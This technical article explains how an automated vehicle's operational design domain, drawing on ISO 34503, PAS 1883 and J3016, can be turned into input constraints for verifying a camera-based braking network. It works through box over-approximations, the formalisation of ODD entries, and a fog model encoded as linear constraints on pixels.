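# Translating operational design domains into input constraints for neural network verification

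## Operational design domains and what a verifier needs

An operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions in which a manufacturer has designed an automated vehicle to drive, including the roads, weather, light and traffic. Its entries use words and physical units, such as "rain below 2.5 mm/h", because regulators, insurers and test engineers have to read them. Neural network verification uses mathematical methods to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, including inputs that nobody thought to test. It seems well suited to ODDs because a manufacturer would like to prove, for example, that the car brakes for a stationary vehicle everywhere inside its ODD.

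Verification software works on sets of network inputs. The input of a camera network is an array of pixel brightnesses, while an ODD uses quantities such as millimetres of rain and metres of lane width, so its entries must be translated into constraints on pixel values. Some entries translate exactly, others only through a model of the camera, and a few cannot be translated because they leave no trace in the image.

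### The definition and the documents behind it

The standard definition comes from J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which also defines the six levels of driving automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, uses the wording of the 2018 edition, which defines an ODD as the set of conditions in which "a given driving automation system or feature thereof is specifically designed to function". According to a note, these conditions include limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. An ODD is the maker's commitment about the conditions the system is designed for, and testing and verification are used to check whether the system works throughout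 them.

For a catalogue of what an ODD can restrict, engineers turn to ISO 34503, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023). It arranges the possible restrictions in a hierarchy, and each entry in the hierarchy is an attribute. ISO sorts the attributes into three classes at the top:

- Scenery elements keep a fixed place. They include the drivable area (type of road, geometry, lanes, surface), junctions, and zones such as school zones. A drawbridge is scenery too, because its location stays the same while its state changes.
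- Environmental conditions include weather (rainfall, snowfall, wind), particulates in the air, illumination and connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are the things that move, meaning other traffic and the automated vehicle itself.

The grouping takes no account of sensors. Rainfall, which changes a camera image, sits in the same class as connectivity, which does not.

*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a British forerunner of the ISO taxonomy, used nearly the same three classes. It was published as PAS 1883:2020. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that BSI can produce quickly when an industry needs one. The 2020 document's content was used in ISO 34503, as BSI (2025) explains, and BSI then rewrote PAS 1883 as a guide to applying the ISO standard. The new version has more examples and more on the grammar of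 ODD statements, and it omits whatever the ISO text had replaced. BSI withdrew the 2020 version on 25 March 2025. A requirement attributed to "PAS 1883" is therefore ambiguous without the year, since it could refer to the 2020 specification or the 2025 guidance.

ISO still lists the first edition of ISO 34503, from August 2023, as current. J3016 was first published in January 2014 and last revised in April 2021. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) use that revision in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* and call J3016 today's prevalent taxonomy, though they also collect much criticism of its levels. A successor is in preparation. The technically equivalent international version, PAS 22736 (ISO/SAE, 2021), was still current but under review in September 2026, and DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of work on a replacement to August 2023.

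The ODD is part of a system's specification and should not be confused with the target operational domain, which is the set of conditions the system will meet where it is meant to be deployed, or the current operational domain, which is the set of conditions around the vehicle at this moment. ISO states that the target domain is often larger than the ODD, but also, in the same clause, that the ODD can be expected to contain the target domain. Both cases occur in practice. Where the target domain is larger, a proof about the ODD covers only part of what the vehicle will meet, so the system needs some way to detect when it reaches the ODD's boundary and hand over or stop.

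### A sample ODD

Consider a neural network that watches the road through one forward camera and triggers emergency braking. J3016 puts automatic emergency braking, taken alone, outside its levels, because the brake intervenes for a moment and the driver remains the driver. But SAE International counts crash avoidance as part of any system at Levels 3 to 5, which performs the whole driving task. So let the network belong to a Level 3 motorway system, one that drives by itself and asks a human to take over when it reaches its limits. Its ODD has these entries:

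| Attribute | Limit | ISO class |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | motorway | scenery |
| Lane width | at least 3.7 m | scenery |
| Curve radius | at least 500 m | scenery |
| Fog | visibility at least 150 m | environment |
| Rain | below 2.5 mm/h, one-minute average | environment |
| Sun elevation | 10° to 60° | environment |
| Positioning | satellite positioning available | environment |
| Own speed | up to 70 km/h, or 40 km/h in rain | dynamic |
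| Traffic density | at most 20 vehicles per km of lane | dynamic |
| Pedestrians | none | dynamic |

The rain limit and the two speeds follow examples in ISO 34503, where 2.5 mm/h is the upper end of light rain. Khastgir's 2020 text uses the same numbers for the speeds but gives them in miles per hour, as 70 and 40 mph (113 and 64 km/h). Copying limits from one ODD into another can therefore introduce errors if the units are not checked.

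Each row looks like a constraint, and most are constraints on the world. Turning them into clean inequalities, with the right units and averaging times, is a separate task. Even after that, the result is a set of road and weather conditions, which a verifier cannot use directly.

### The verification query

Mathematically, a trained network is a function f. Here it takes a list x of n numbers, the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and returns a braking score. A verification query asks whether the following statement is true:

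for all x in S, the output f(x) satisfies P.

S is the input region, the set of inputs that the proof has to cover. P is the property, for instance "the braking score is above 0.5". A verifier is a program that tries to prove the statement or find a counterexample, which is an x in S that violates P. It may run out of time before doing either.

In robustness proofs, S is usually a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a small fixed distance ε of a given input x₀. The common choice is the maximum norm, under which the distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. Each pixel can then change by at most ε, independently of the others, so the "ball" is a box. A proof over this box shows that no disturbance of that size can spoil the network's answer on that one image, which helps protect against, for example, someone who tampers with pixels. The box has little to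 do with an ODD, though, because it contains every pattern of small changes, while rain and low sun change thousands of pixels together in particular patterns, often by a large amount.

Verifiers can handle sets other than balls, but they work best when S is defined by bounds on each input or by linear constraints such as 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1. This is because they calculate bounds layer by layer. For example, suppose one unit of a network computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 and replaces a negative result with zero (the ReLU function, the usual nonlinear step in such networks). If x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, the sum ranges from −2 (at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1) to 3 (at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0), so the unit's output lies between 0 and 3. The verifier passes this interval to the next layer and repeats the calculation until it has an interval for the braking score. If the whole interval satisfies P, the proof is done. This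 takes two evaluations per unit, even though the box of allowed inputs contains infinitely many points.

Such intervals are often too wide to prove anything, so the verifier then splits the problem into cases. A ReLU unit is either active (it passes its sum on) or inactive (it returns zero). Once the program assumes one of these states for every unit, the entire network becomes a linear function. If S and P also consist of linear constraints, the search for a counterexample in each case is a linear program, which standard solvers handle reliably even with many thousands of variables. There can be up to 2 to the power of the number of units combinations of states, and much of the work in building verifiers is finding ways to rule out most of them early. If S had curved boundaries, every subproblem would contain a curved constraint, and solvers for such problems can handle far fewer variables.

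### From the world to the image

What connects the table above to a region S is the camera, together with everything between the camera and the scene. Write this connection as a function, the sensor map h:

x = h(w, ξ).

Here w stands for the world variables, the measurable quantities on which the ODD sets limits: lane width, curve radius, rain rate, sun elevation and so on. The Greek letter ξ (xi) stands for everything else that affects the image and that the ODD leaves open. That includes the colour and position of the car ahead, the age of the asphalt, the clouds, the compass direction of the sun, the exposure time, the dirt on the windscreen and the electronic noise in the sensor. The inputs that a proof about the ODD has to cover then form the image set

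X = { h(w, ξ) : w in the ODD, ξ allowed }.

The ODD supplies the range of w but not the range of ξ, and writing the ODD more carefully cannot fully close that gap. ISO accepts that in all practical cases an ODD definition will not cover everything that can occur where the system operates. ISO also deliberately leaves some matters out of the ODD. The behaviour of other road users, such as a lorry cutting in, belongs to a scenario, which is a separate description that test engineers combine with the ODD.

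Whoever sets up the proof has to decide which values of ξ to allow. If they allow any value, X contains the image of a lorry whose rear doors carry a life-size photograph of an empty motorway, and no network that sees only this image can be expected to brake. If they fix ξ to one stretch of road, one grey car and one exposure time, X contains only images that differ in the ODD's own variables. The query becomes much easier, but the proof covers only that road, car and exposure time. A claim that a network is "verified over its ODD" therefore means little without the range of ξ.

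The map h raises a different difficulty, because nobody has an exact formula for how a physical camera turns scenes into images. A proof uses a model of the camera instead, and the proof holds for real images only as far as the model matches the device.

Given h, there are two ways to pose the query. One is to describe X, or a simpler set containing it, by constraints on pixels and use that as S. The other is to put h in front of the network and check whether f(h(w, ξ)) satisfies P for all w in the ODD and all allowed ξ. In this second form, the input region is again defined by ranges of world variables, such as sun elevation between 10° and 60° or lane width of at least 3.7 m, which verifiers handle well. The difficulty is now finding an h that the verifier can process, such as a short formula or another neural network. Researchers have found such an h for some attributes but not for others.

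Specifying the property P also requires information about the world. Braking is correct when a stationary car is 30 m ahead but not when the lane is empty, so no single P suits all of X. The usual remedy is to divide X according to the relevant fact, in this case whether an obstacle is within braking distance, and use a separate query for each part.

### An example with two pixels

A camera with two pixels is enough to show why the shape of X causes trouble. Let the first pixel look at a white post 50 m away and the second at a white post 150 m away. Black smoke lies evenly over the road, of a kind that absorbs light and adds none of its own. (Fog is more complicated, because it also scatters daylight towards the camera.) Let t be the share of light that survives 50 m of this smoke. Light from the far post has to cross three such stretches, so

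x₁ = t and x₂ = t³.

Suppose the ODD permits smoke down to t = 0.5. As the smoke thickens from nothing to this limit, the image moves along a curve from (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.125). This curve is the whole image set, and it has no area because both pixels depend only on t.

The smallest box around the curve allows x₁ between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between 0.125 and 1. One of its corners is the image (1, 0.125), in which the near post is at full brightness and the far one has almost vanished, which no even layer of smoke can produce. On the usual scale of 256 brightness steps, the box contains 28,672 different two-pixel images, and the curve passes through 351 of them, about one in 82. A real camera has a million pixels or more, so its box has at least that many dimensions, even though the smoke still varies along only one.

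An example query is whether the simple network f(x) = x₁ − x₂ always outputs at most 0.5. This property holds on the curve, where t − t³ never exceeds 0.385, but fails over the box, where f reaches 0.875 at the impossible corner. A verifier given the box as its input region would report this corner as a counterexample. The result would be correct for the box, but the engineer would learn nothing from it about the network's behavior in smoke.

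The box is an over-approximation of the image set, meaning a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it. If a property holds for every input in the box, it also holds for every input in X. However, a counterexample in the box may lie outside X, so it doesn't prove that the property fails on X. The aim is therefore a set simple enough for the verifier to handle and tight enough for the proof to succeed.

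There are two standard ways to tighten it. The first is to add linear constraints that tie the pixels to each other. The curve bends upwards, so it lies below the straight line between its endpoints and above its tangents at those endpoints, which gives

- x₂ ≤ 1.75x₁ − 0.75
- x₂ ≥ 3x₁ − 2
- x₂ ≥ 0.75x₁ − 0.25

These three inequalities describe a triangle with 16% of the area of the box. The largest value of f on the triangle is 0.444, so the property now has a valid proof. The other way is to cut the range of t into equal pieces and put a separate box around each piece of the curve. In this example, four boxes are too few because one of them still permits a value of 0.506, but five are enough. This takes five queries instead of one, and the number of queries grows quickly with the number of world variables. Eight variables with five pieces each would take 390,625 queries.

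A norm ball does worse than the plain box. A ball of radius 8/255 around the clear image (1, 1), a common size in robustness work, reaches only t = 0.989, a trace of smoke that a driver would hardly notice. To include all the permitted smoke, the ball would need a radius of 0.875, which would exclude very little.

So far both posts have been white. Suppose instead that each may reflect anything from 10% to 100% of the light, independently of the other. The paint becomes part of ξ, and the image is x₁ = at, x₂ = bt³, with a and b between 0.1 and 1. Every image in the box can now occur, including the corner (1, 0.125), which shows a white post and a dark post in perfectly clear air, so the property that f(x) is at most 0.5 is false. The earlier proof was correct, but it covered only two white posts. The same thing happens with real cameras, which is why so much of the work begins from a base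 scene, one concrete image or 3D scene from which a program computes a family of changed images. Fixing the scene keeps the image set thin but limits the claim to that scene.

### Computing the set and recognising its members

Translating an ODD into constraints on images can mean either of two tasks, which differ in difficulty and use. The first is to compute X, or a tight over-approximation of it, from the ODD. A verifier needs this before the vehicle goes on the road. A simulator can render ten thousand images from conditions inside the ODD, and these points of X are useful for testing, but the input region of a proof has to contain every point of X.

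The other task is to decide whether a given image belongs to X, using a procedure called a membership test. This matters while the vehicle is driving, because ISO expects an automated system to compare its current operational domain with its ODD and to react before leaving it. For the two white posts, the test is trivial. It reads t from the first pixel, then checks that t is at least 0.5 and that the second pixel equals t³. The image (0.8, 0.512) passes and (0.8, 0.6) does not. In general, the test has to search for a permitted w and ξ from which h would have produced the image, and being able to compute h forwards does not guarantee that this search can be done.

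Even a correct answer about whether an image belongs to X can mislead about whether the vehicle is inside its ODD. Two white posts in smoke with t = 0.4, well beyond the limit, give the image (0.4, 0.064). If the paint is unknown, two darker posts in permitted smoke, with t = 0.86, give exactly the same image. The image therefore belongs to X, even though the vehicle that recorded it in the thicker smoke was outside its ODD.

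## Rewriting ODD statements as conditions on measurable quantities

The first step of the translation is to turn each line of the ODD into a condition on world variables that is either true or false in any given situation. This step does not involve the camera. "Lane width at least 3.7 m" translates easily to L ≥ 3.7, where L is the lane width in metres. Most of the other lines can be read in two or more ways, which lead to different sets of allowed situations.

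ISO provides for three types of statement in an ODD definition. Inclusions admit something (motorways), exclusions rule something out (pedestrians), and conditional statements make one attribute depend on another (40 km/h in rain). BSI's 2020 specification offers English sentence patterns for them, "we allow" and "we do not allow", followed by a list of exceptions. One of its examples allows motorways but lists rainfall as an exception. BSI also prints this ODD as a checklist, which omits the exception because a table with one row per attribute cannot show that one attribute depends on another.

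ISO also requires an objective measurement for every attribute, which in practice means a quantity, a unit and a way of measuring it. BSI's annex includes an ODD from the Capri project's off-road trial in Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. Its checklist gives no such measurement for snow and standing water, which it permits on the ground in "small depths only". Nobody can turn "small" into an inequality without asking the people who wrote it. The text version of the same ODD omits the phrase, and so allows snow and standing water of any depth.

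### General terms and omissions

Developers may choose how far down the ISO taxonomy to go, but if they name a parent attribute, they must make sure that all its predefined subattributes lie within the ODD, even those the text never mentions. ISO gives rain as an example. If a system can handle only light rain, its ODD should specify light rain, because "rainfall" alone includes every class. BSI's highest class, cloudburst, starts at 100 mm/h and has no upper limit.

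This rule means more tests for a test engineer and a larger input region for a proof. Suppose the sample ODD permitted "particulates" instead of fog, with visibility of at least 150 m. BSI lists marine particles, mist and fog, sand and dust, smoke and pollution, and volcanic ash under that heading. These scatter and absorb light differently, so the developer would need several models of the camera image, whereas fog alone might need only one. ISO also divides each road type into roads with and without active traffic management, so the sample ODD's "motorway" includes motorways whose overhead signs change the speed limit during the day. A similar rule applies to zones, where everything inside a geofence (a boundary drawn on a map) belongs to the ODD unless the text excludes it. A geofence drawn loosely around a motorway would therefore include the car parks of its service areas.

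A hierarchy also limits what a single term can express. *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), from the British transport innovation centre Connected Places Catapult, gives the example of a taxonomy that groups roads into urban and rural, so that no parent term covers "all dual carriageways". The paper also leaves open how an ODD language should handle combinations such as "priority junction where speed limit > 40mph". A logical formula can easily express both, because it can join any conditions with "and" and "or", wherever they are in the taxonomy.

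An ODD needs a convention for attributes it does not mention. The sample ODD, for example, has no entry for snow, tunnels or roadworks. ASAM, an industry association that writes standards for automotive software, describes two conventions in the concept paper for its ODD language. In permissive mode, an ODD allows everything it does not exclude, so the sample ODD would include snow-covered motorways. In restrictive mode, it allows only what it lists, so the sample ODD would exclude snow, but also asphalt, because it names no road surface. Whoever writes a restrictive ODD therefore has to go through the whole taxonomy. This is laborious, but it leaves a smaller set to verify, and the verification claim does not cover anything they forgot.

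### Wording that changes the set

For curved roads, the same example in BSI's annex has the condition "we allow radius of curvature [< 1/500 m]". The intended quantity was evidently curvature, the reciprocal of the radius. A curvature below 1/500 per metre corresponds to a radius above 500 m. Taken literally, the condition allows only bends with a radius below 2 mm. No road has such bends, so the ODD would contain only the straight roads that another line allows. A proof over this set would probably succeed more easily than the proof the developer needed. The checklist version contains the same error.

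Curvature is a better variable for a verifier than radius. If left-hand bends are positive and right-hand bends negative, the limit becomes −0.002 ≤ κ ≤ 0.002, with a straight road at κ = 0. Expressed as a radius, the same set runs from 500 m to infinity for bends in each direction, which is awkward for a program that calculates with bounds.

A rainfall rate in mm/h is an average, and BSI requires the ODD to state the time interval and spatial scale of the averaging. The sample ODD uses one minute. An average of 2.4 mm/h over a minute, which counts as light rain, delivers 0.04 mm of water. If all of it falls within ten seconds, the rate during those seconds is 14.4 mm/h, which BSI classes as heavy rain (7.6 to 50 mm/h). In general, a one-minute limit of 2.5 mm/h allows up to 150/τ mm/h during a burst of τ seconds, so a one-second burst can reach 150 mm/h, above the threshold for a cloudburst.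 A camera exposure usually lasts a few milliseconds, so the limit puts no useful bound on the rain in a single image.

BSI warns that the rain at the vehicle may be much heavier than the stated average. For wind, it asks for a mean over an interval, with two to ten minutes recommended, and a separate gust value, which is the highest mean over any three seconds. An ODD could likewise limit rain to 2.5 mm/h over a minute and to some higher rate over three seconds. Without the second limit, whoever sets up the proof has to choose a peak rate and should state it in the claim.

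"One-minute average" can mean the average over a clock minute or over the most recent sixty seconds. If one ten-second burst of rain falls at the end of a clock minute and another at the start of the next, each delivering 0.04 mm, both clock minutes average 2.4 mm/h and are within the limit. But a sixty-second period containing both bursts averages 4.8 mm/h. The measurement area also affects the result. A rain gauge measures at one point, whereas a rainfall radar pixel may cover several square kilometres, over which a local shower largely averages out. According to BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the scope statement for the revised guide, the guide will include detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time.

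Like averages, class names are unreliable, because sources define them differently. "Heavy rain" starts at 7.6 mm/h in BSI's list, while an example in ASAM's concept paper defines it as more than 5 mm/h with drops larger than 1 mm. Rain of 6 mm/h with 2 mm drops is therefore moderate under BSI's definition and heavy under ASAM's. Numbers should replace class names before anyone builds a query.

Whoever writes an ODD also has to choose whether to describe weather by its physical properties or by its effect. As Connected Places Catapult point out, quantities such as drop size and rainfall intensity are more useful as inputs for models, but forecasts and historical records seldom contain them in enough detail. Visibility, an effect, is easier to understand and to find in records. The sample ODD mixes the two approaches, with rain as a cause and fog as an effect, so it is unclear whether the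 150 m visibility limit also applies when rain, not fog, reduces visibility.

### The sample ODD as a formula

These decisions give each entry of the sample ODD a variable and a condition. The variable for visibility is the meteorological optical range (MOR), the path length over which air reduces a light beam to 5% of its original luminous flux.

| Symbol | Quantity | Condition | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
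| T | road type | T = motorway | what counts as a motorway in each country |
| L | lane width, m | L ≥ 3.7 | upper limit |
| κ | curvature, 1/m | −0.002 ≤ κ ≤ 0.002 | centre of the road or of the vehicle's own lane |
| M | MOR, m | M ≥ 150 | fog only, or rain as well |
| R | rain over the last minute, mm/h | 0 ≤ R < 2.5 | peak rate within the minute |
| θ | sun elevation, degrees | 10 ≤ θ ≤ 60 | cloud cover |
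| G | satellite positioning | G = available | required accuracy |
| D | vehicles per km of lane | 0 ≤ D ≤ 20 | stretch of road over which to count |
| N | pedestrians | N = 0 | on the carriageway, or anywhere in view |
| v | own speed, km/h | 0 ≤ v ≤ 70 | time allowed for slowing down when rain starts |

The whole ODD is then one formula, in which ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or":

T = motorway ∧ L ≥ 3.7 ∧ −0.002 ≤ κ ≤ 0.002 ∧ M ≥ 150 ∧ 0 ≤ R < 2.5 ∧ 10 ≤ θ ≤ 60 ∧ G = available ∧ 0 ≤ D ≤ 20 ∧ N = 0 ∧ 0 ≤ v ≤ 70 ∧ (R = 0 ∨ v ≤ 40).

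The bracket at the end expresses the rain-dependent speed limit. The rule "If it rains, drive at 40 km/h or less" is satisfied exactly when it is not raining or the speed is at most 40 km/h.

The bracket makes the formula describe a union of two boxes. Without it, the formula would describe a single box, with a separate range for each variable. In the dry box, R = 0 and v runs from 0 to 70. In the wet box, R lies between 0 and 2.5, and v runs from 0 to 40. No single list of linear constraints that must all hold can describe this union, because if two points satisfy such a list, so does the point halfway between them. A dry road at 70 km/h and 2 mm/h of rain at 40 km/h both belong to the ODD, but the halfway point, 1 mm/h at 55 km/h, does not.

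The developer can therefore run two queries, one for each box, and claim that the network is verified over the ODD when both succeed. A single query over the smallest box containing both, an over-approximation, would also be sound. However, 43% of that box's area in the plane of R and v lies outside the ODD. Adding the constraint v ≤ 70 − 12R removes half of this excess and keeps every permitted point. Including the excess would require the network to recognise obstacles in rain at greater distances than the ODD requires, because a car needs about three times the distance to stop from 70 km/h as from 40 km/h at the same deceleration.

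Each additional conditional statement can double the number of boxes. Exclusions can also increase it, because cutting a combination of ranges out of the middle of a box means the verifier needs several smaller boxes to cover the rest.

Some entries still lack a finite range. "At least 3.7 m" includes every wider lane, but a verifier that calculates with bounds needs an upper limit. If the engineer who builds the query sets that limit at 5 m, it should also go into the ODD, because otherwise the proof covers only part of the ODD. The strict inequality R < 2.5 can safely become R ≤ 2.5, the form verifiers usually work with, because the change only makes the set slightly larger.

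ISO lets a manufacturer set a time limit on a condition, such as "up to 2 min of heavy rainfall". This becomes an ordinary inequality if we add a variable for the minutes since the heavy rain began. But a network that processes one image at a time receives much the same picture in the first minute of heavy rain as in the tenth. The image set therefore has to include heavy rain, even though the limit shortens the vehicle's exposure to it.

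### Languages for writing ODDs

Several recent works make ODDs formal or machine-readable, and some describe the result as verification. None includes a sensor map, so none produces a set of pixel arrays that a network verifier could use.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) gives the most explicit mathematics. Each attribute has a set of possible values, and the operational domain is the product of these sets, meaning all combinations of one value from each. An ODD is the subset of combinations that satisfy a specification, which consists of comparisons such as "speed < 60 km/h" joined by "not" and "and". Monitoring means checking whether the current values satisfy the specification. Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, but the grammar can already express the one in the sample ODD as "not (rain and more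 than 40 km/h)". It cannot express conditions on duration unless the duration or the average is itself made an attribute.

Even a formal version of an ODD statement can change its meaning. Shakeri's example first describes the ODD in words, as motorways "where pedestrians are prohibited" and speeds "up to" 60 km/h. The formula then requires that no pedestrian be present and that the speed be below 60 km/h. The change to the speed limit hardly matters, but the change to the pedestrian condition does, because people sometimes walk on a motorway after a breakdown. That scene is inside the ODD under the text, so the car has to deal with it, but outside the ODD under the formula. Connected Places Catapult had already warned that neither a traffic rule nor the actual behaviour of road users can be reliably inferred from the other, so an ODD may have to state both.

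*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) translates an ODD from YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, into formulas of this type for Z3. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of values can make a logical formula true. It can check whether an ODD contradicts itself and whether a given situation lies inside it. In the paper's parking example, the ODD excludes snow-covered surfaces on the shoulder of the road, and the solver correctly rejects a situation with both. Running time grew roughly linearly with the number of situations, in tests of up to 5,000 situations on ODDs with 6 and 1,000 variables. Applied to the sample ODD, the tool should reject 2 mm/h of rain at 55 km/h. But it would accept the radius condition "< 1/500 m", because a radius of 1 mm satisfies the inequality and the solver doesn't check whether a road could have such a radius.

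A range check would catch that slip. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses a configuration language from Apple to build a template of the ISO taxonomy, in which each attribute has a type and a permitted range. The example caps the speed limit at 30, and entering 31 stops the program with an error message. With a plausible minimum radius in the template, a value of 2 mm would fail in the same way. The check depends on suitable ranges, however. The example template accepts lane widths from 2.7 to 3.2 m and would reject the 3.7 m of the sample ODD. Its exported file gives a lane dimension of 2.8 and a speed limit of 15.0 without units, and doesn't show whether 2.8 is a minimum or an exact width. Skoglund and colleagues rate human readability as only partly achieved, because the code does not refer directly to the ISO taxonomy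 and someone has to translate the terms carefully.

ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a standard for exchanging ODDs between companies, on 3 April 2025. This remains the current version, although Skoglund and colleagues still describe the standard as forthcoming. OpenODD defines a data model with taxonomies and rules for inclusion and exclusion. Users can write an ODD in YAML, in a spreadsheet or in ASAM's language for test scenarios, and convert between these formats. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a Volkswagen engineer at a 2026 ASAM seminar outlined the standard's use at the company's subsidiary MOIA America. Checking requires separate tools, since the standard supplies only the format.

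ASAM's earlier concept paper treats an ODD as a function that assigns true or false to every combination of variable values, including borderline cases, which is the form a verification query needs. The paper's requirements make units compulsory, but elsewhere in the document a number without a unit counts as an SI value. By that convention, a speed limit written as 70 would mean 70 m/s, or 252 km/h.

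Of these works, only *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*, Rabe's 2026 doctoral plan, extends to images. It represents the ODD as a set of scenarios, each with a motion model for the automated vehicle, models for the surrounding traffic and a description of the environment. A function then assigns to each scenario the recorded data points that belong to it. Rabe wants to use this assignment to determine whether each scenario has any data, whether it has enough, and whether the dataset is biased, but has yet to run the planned trials on three public driving datasets. For a camera network the data points are images, so the method does reach the network's input, but it covers only the images that were recorded. It can show that a dataset has no images of light rain with a low sun, for example, but cannot supply a region of the input space that contains all such images.

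### From the vehicle's ODD to the network's

Every entry so far describes the whole vehicle, but the verifier examines one network inside it. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an aviation procedure for deriving the network's conditions from the vehicle's. Engineers start with the operating conditions of the aircraft and allocate a part of them to each subsystem, then to a machine-learning constituent (one or more trained models together with the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs), and finally to the model itself. At each level, they refine the conditions to suit the component.

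In one example, a constituent that helps during take-off is allocated speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 ft below sea level to 15,000 ft above it. Data on take-offs below sea level are too scarce to train a model, so the model's altitude range starts at 0 ft. Another function must take over at airports below sea level, because the aircraft still has to take off from them. An allocation can also give the model a wider range than the whole system has, to make the model more robust.

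The braking network needs changes of both kinds. It does not use satellite positioning, so that entry can go to another component. Its range for rain has to extend beyond the ODD limit. If the rain sensor reads 20% too low, the system will accept true rates of up to 3.1 mm/h. When the rain does exceed the limit, the system keeps driving until the driver has taken over. If that takes ten seconds at 40 km/h, the car covers 111 m outside its ODD, and the network must still brake for obstacles. The conditional speed limit creates a similar gap, because a car travelling at 70 km/h when rain starts cannot slow to 40 km/h at once and is outside the ODD until it does. The network's range should therefore include the first seconds of rain at higher speeds.

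A developer who reuses the vehicle-level text unchanged misses these margins. The text may also contain combinations that never occur. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a take-off at Mach 0 and 15,000 ft, an altitude at which no airport has a runway. The sample ODD allows a sun elevation of 60° in Norway, where the sun never climbs above about 56°. If the system were sold only there, engineers could spend time on a counterexample at 60° that has no bearing on road safety.

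Missing variables are more dangerous. The take-off example specifies only speed and altitude. In air warmer than that of the training data, a flight's speed and altitude can look normal even though it requires a different response. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs novelty data. They lie inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if its parameter list were complete. Dirt on the windscreen could cause the same problem for a camera network, since a car with a smeared windscreen can satisfy every condition in the formula.

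Kaakai and colleagues suggest adding image brightness, contrast and blur as parameters for optical sensors, along with the state of the equipment, such as whether a sensor has failed. These quantities relate more directly to pixel values than anything in the vehicle-level ODD. Monitoring during operation may not reveal parameters that are still missing, because a monitor checks only the parameters already included. A monitor can sometimes detect the effect of a missing parameter when the network's output leaves its plausible range, but a wrong braking score within that range would pass the check.

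## Turning a fog limit into pixel constraints

The fog entry of the sample ODD is now M ≥ 150, where M is the meteorological optical range (MOR) in metres. Of the weather entries, it translates most directly into pixel values, because a short formula describes how fog changes light on its way to a camera. Given a clear photograph of a road and the distance to everything in it, a program can compute how the view would look at any permitted fog density.

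### From visibility to extinction

For the light beam in the definition of MOR, BSI specifies an incandescent lamp with a colour temperature of 2700 K, and a standard curve weights each wavelength by the eye's sensitivity to it. Uniform fog removes the same fraction of the light in every metre, so the share that survives a path of d metres is e^(−βd). The constant β is the extinction coefficient, measured per metre. At d = MOR the share is 5% by definition, which gives

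e^(−β·MOR) = 0.05, and therefore β = −ln(0.05)/MOR ≈ 3.0/MOR.

A visibility of 150 m corresponds to β = 0.02 per metre, so M ≥ 150 becomes 0 ≤ β ≤ 0.02. As with curvature and radius, the reciprocal suits a verifier better, because perfectly clear air has β = 0 but an infinite MOR.

### What fog does to a pixel

Unlike the black smoke in the two-pixel example, fog also adds scattered daylight to the image. This added light, the airlight, is the reason why distant hills look pale. The standard model combines both effects:

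x = c·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd)).

Here c is the pixel's value in clear air, d is the depth (the distance to the object it shows), and A is the brightness of fog so thick that nothing behind it is visible. The second term comes from adding up thin slices of fog. A slice of thickness ds at distance s sends light of strength Aβ·ds towards the camera, and a share e^(−βs) of it arrives. The sum over all slices between the camera and the object is A(1 − e^(−βd)). A foggy pixel is therefore a weighted average of c and A.

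Take a dark car 50 m ahead with a clear value of 0.2, and let the airlight be 0.8. At the ODD's limit, e^(−βd) is 0.37, and the pixel becomes 0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8 × 0.63 ≈ 0.58. Over all permitted fog, it ranges from 0.20 to 0.58. At other distances, the limit has these effects:

| Distance | Light surviving | Dark car (0.2 in clear air) | White lane marking (1.0 in clear air) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 82% | 0.31 | 0.96 |
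| 25 m | 61% | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| 50 m | 37% | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 100 m | 14% | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 150 m | 5% | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The dark pixel brightens and the white one darkens, until at 150 m only 0.04 separates them.

A norm ball of radius 2/255, a common size in robustness proofs, lets the car's pixel vary only between 0.192 and 0.208. The permitted fog can change that pixel by 48 times the radius. At this pixel, the ball covers the effect of fog only when visibility exceeds about 11 km. Covering all the permitted fog would require a radius of 0.38, but a ball that large would also include images in which a car of brightness 0.2 and asphalt of brightness 0.4 have both become 0.3. No network could pass verification on this ball, because the car would be indistinguishable from the road even without fog.

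### Encoding fog in a query

The fog model avoids such images because a single number, β, moves all the pixels together. The encoding is simplest when everything in the picture is equally far away, as in a close view of a flat road sign. Let ε = 1 − e^(−βd) be the weight of the airlight. Each pixel is then

x = c + ε(A − c).

The clear values c come from the base scene and are constants in the query, so x depends linearly on ε. An engineer can therefore add one linear layer in front of the network, with ε as its only input. This would not work with β as the input, because the pixels are nonlinear functions of β. At 50 m, the input region is the interval from 0 to 0.63, however many pixels the image has. If the first bounds are too loose, the verifier can split this interval, which takes little computation in one dimension.

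The airlight A is uncertain, so suppose it lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The formula then contains εA, a product of two unknowns, which is not linear. We can replace this product with a new variable, q = εA. Each pixel becomes x = c − εc + q, and the limits on the airlight become 0.6ε ≤ q ≤ 0.9ε. These constraints are linear, and the encoding is still exact. A colour image needs a separate q for each of its three channels.

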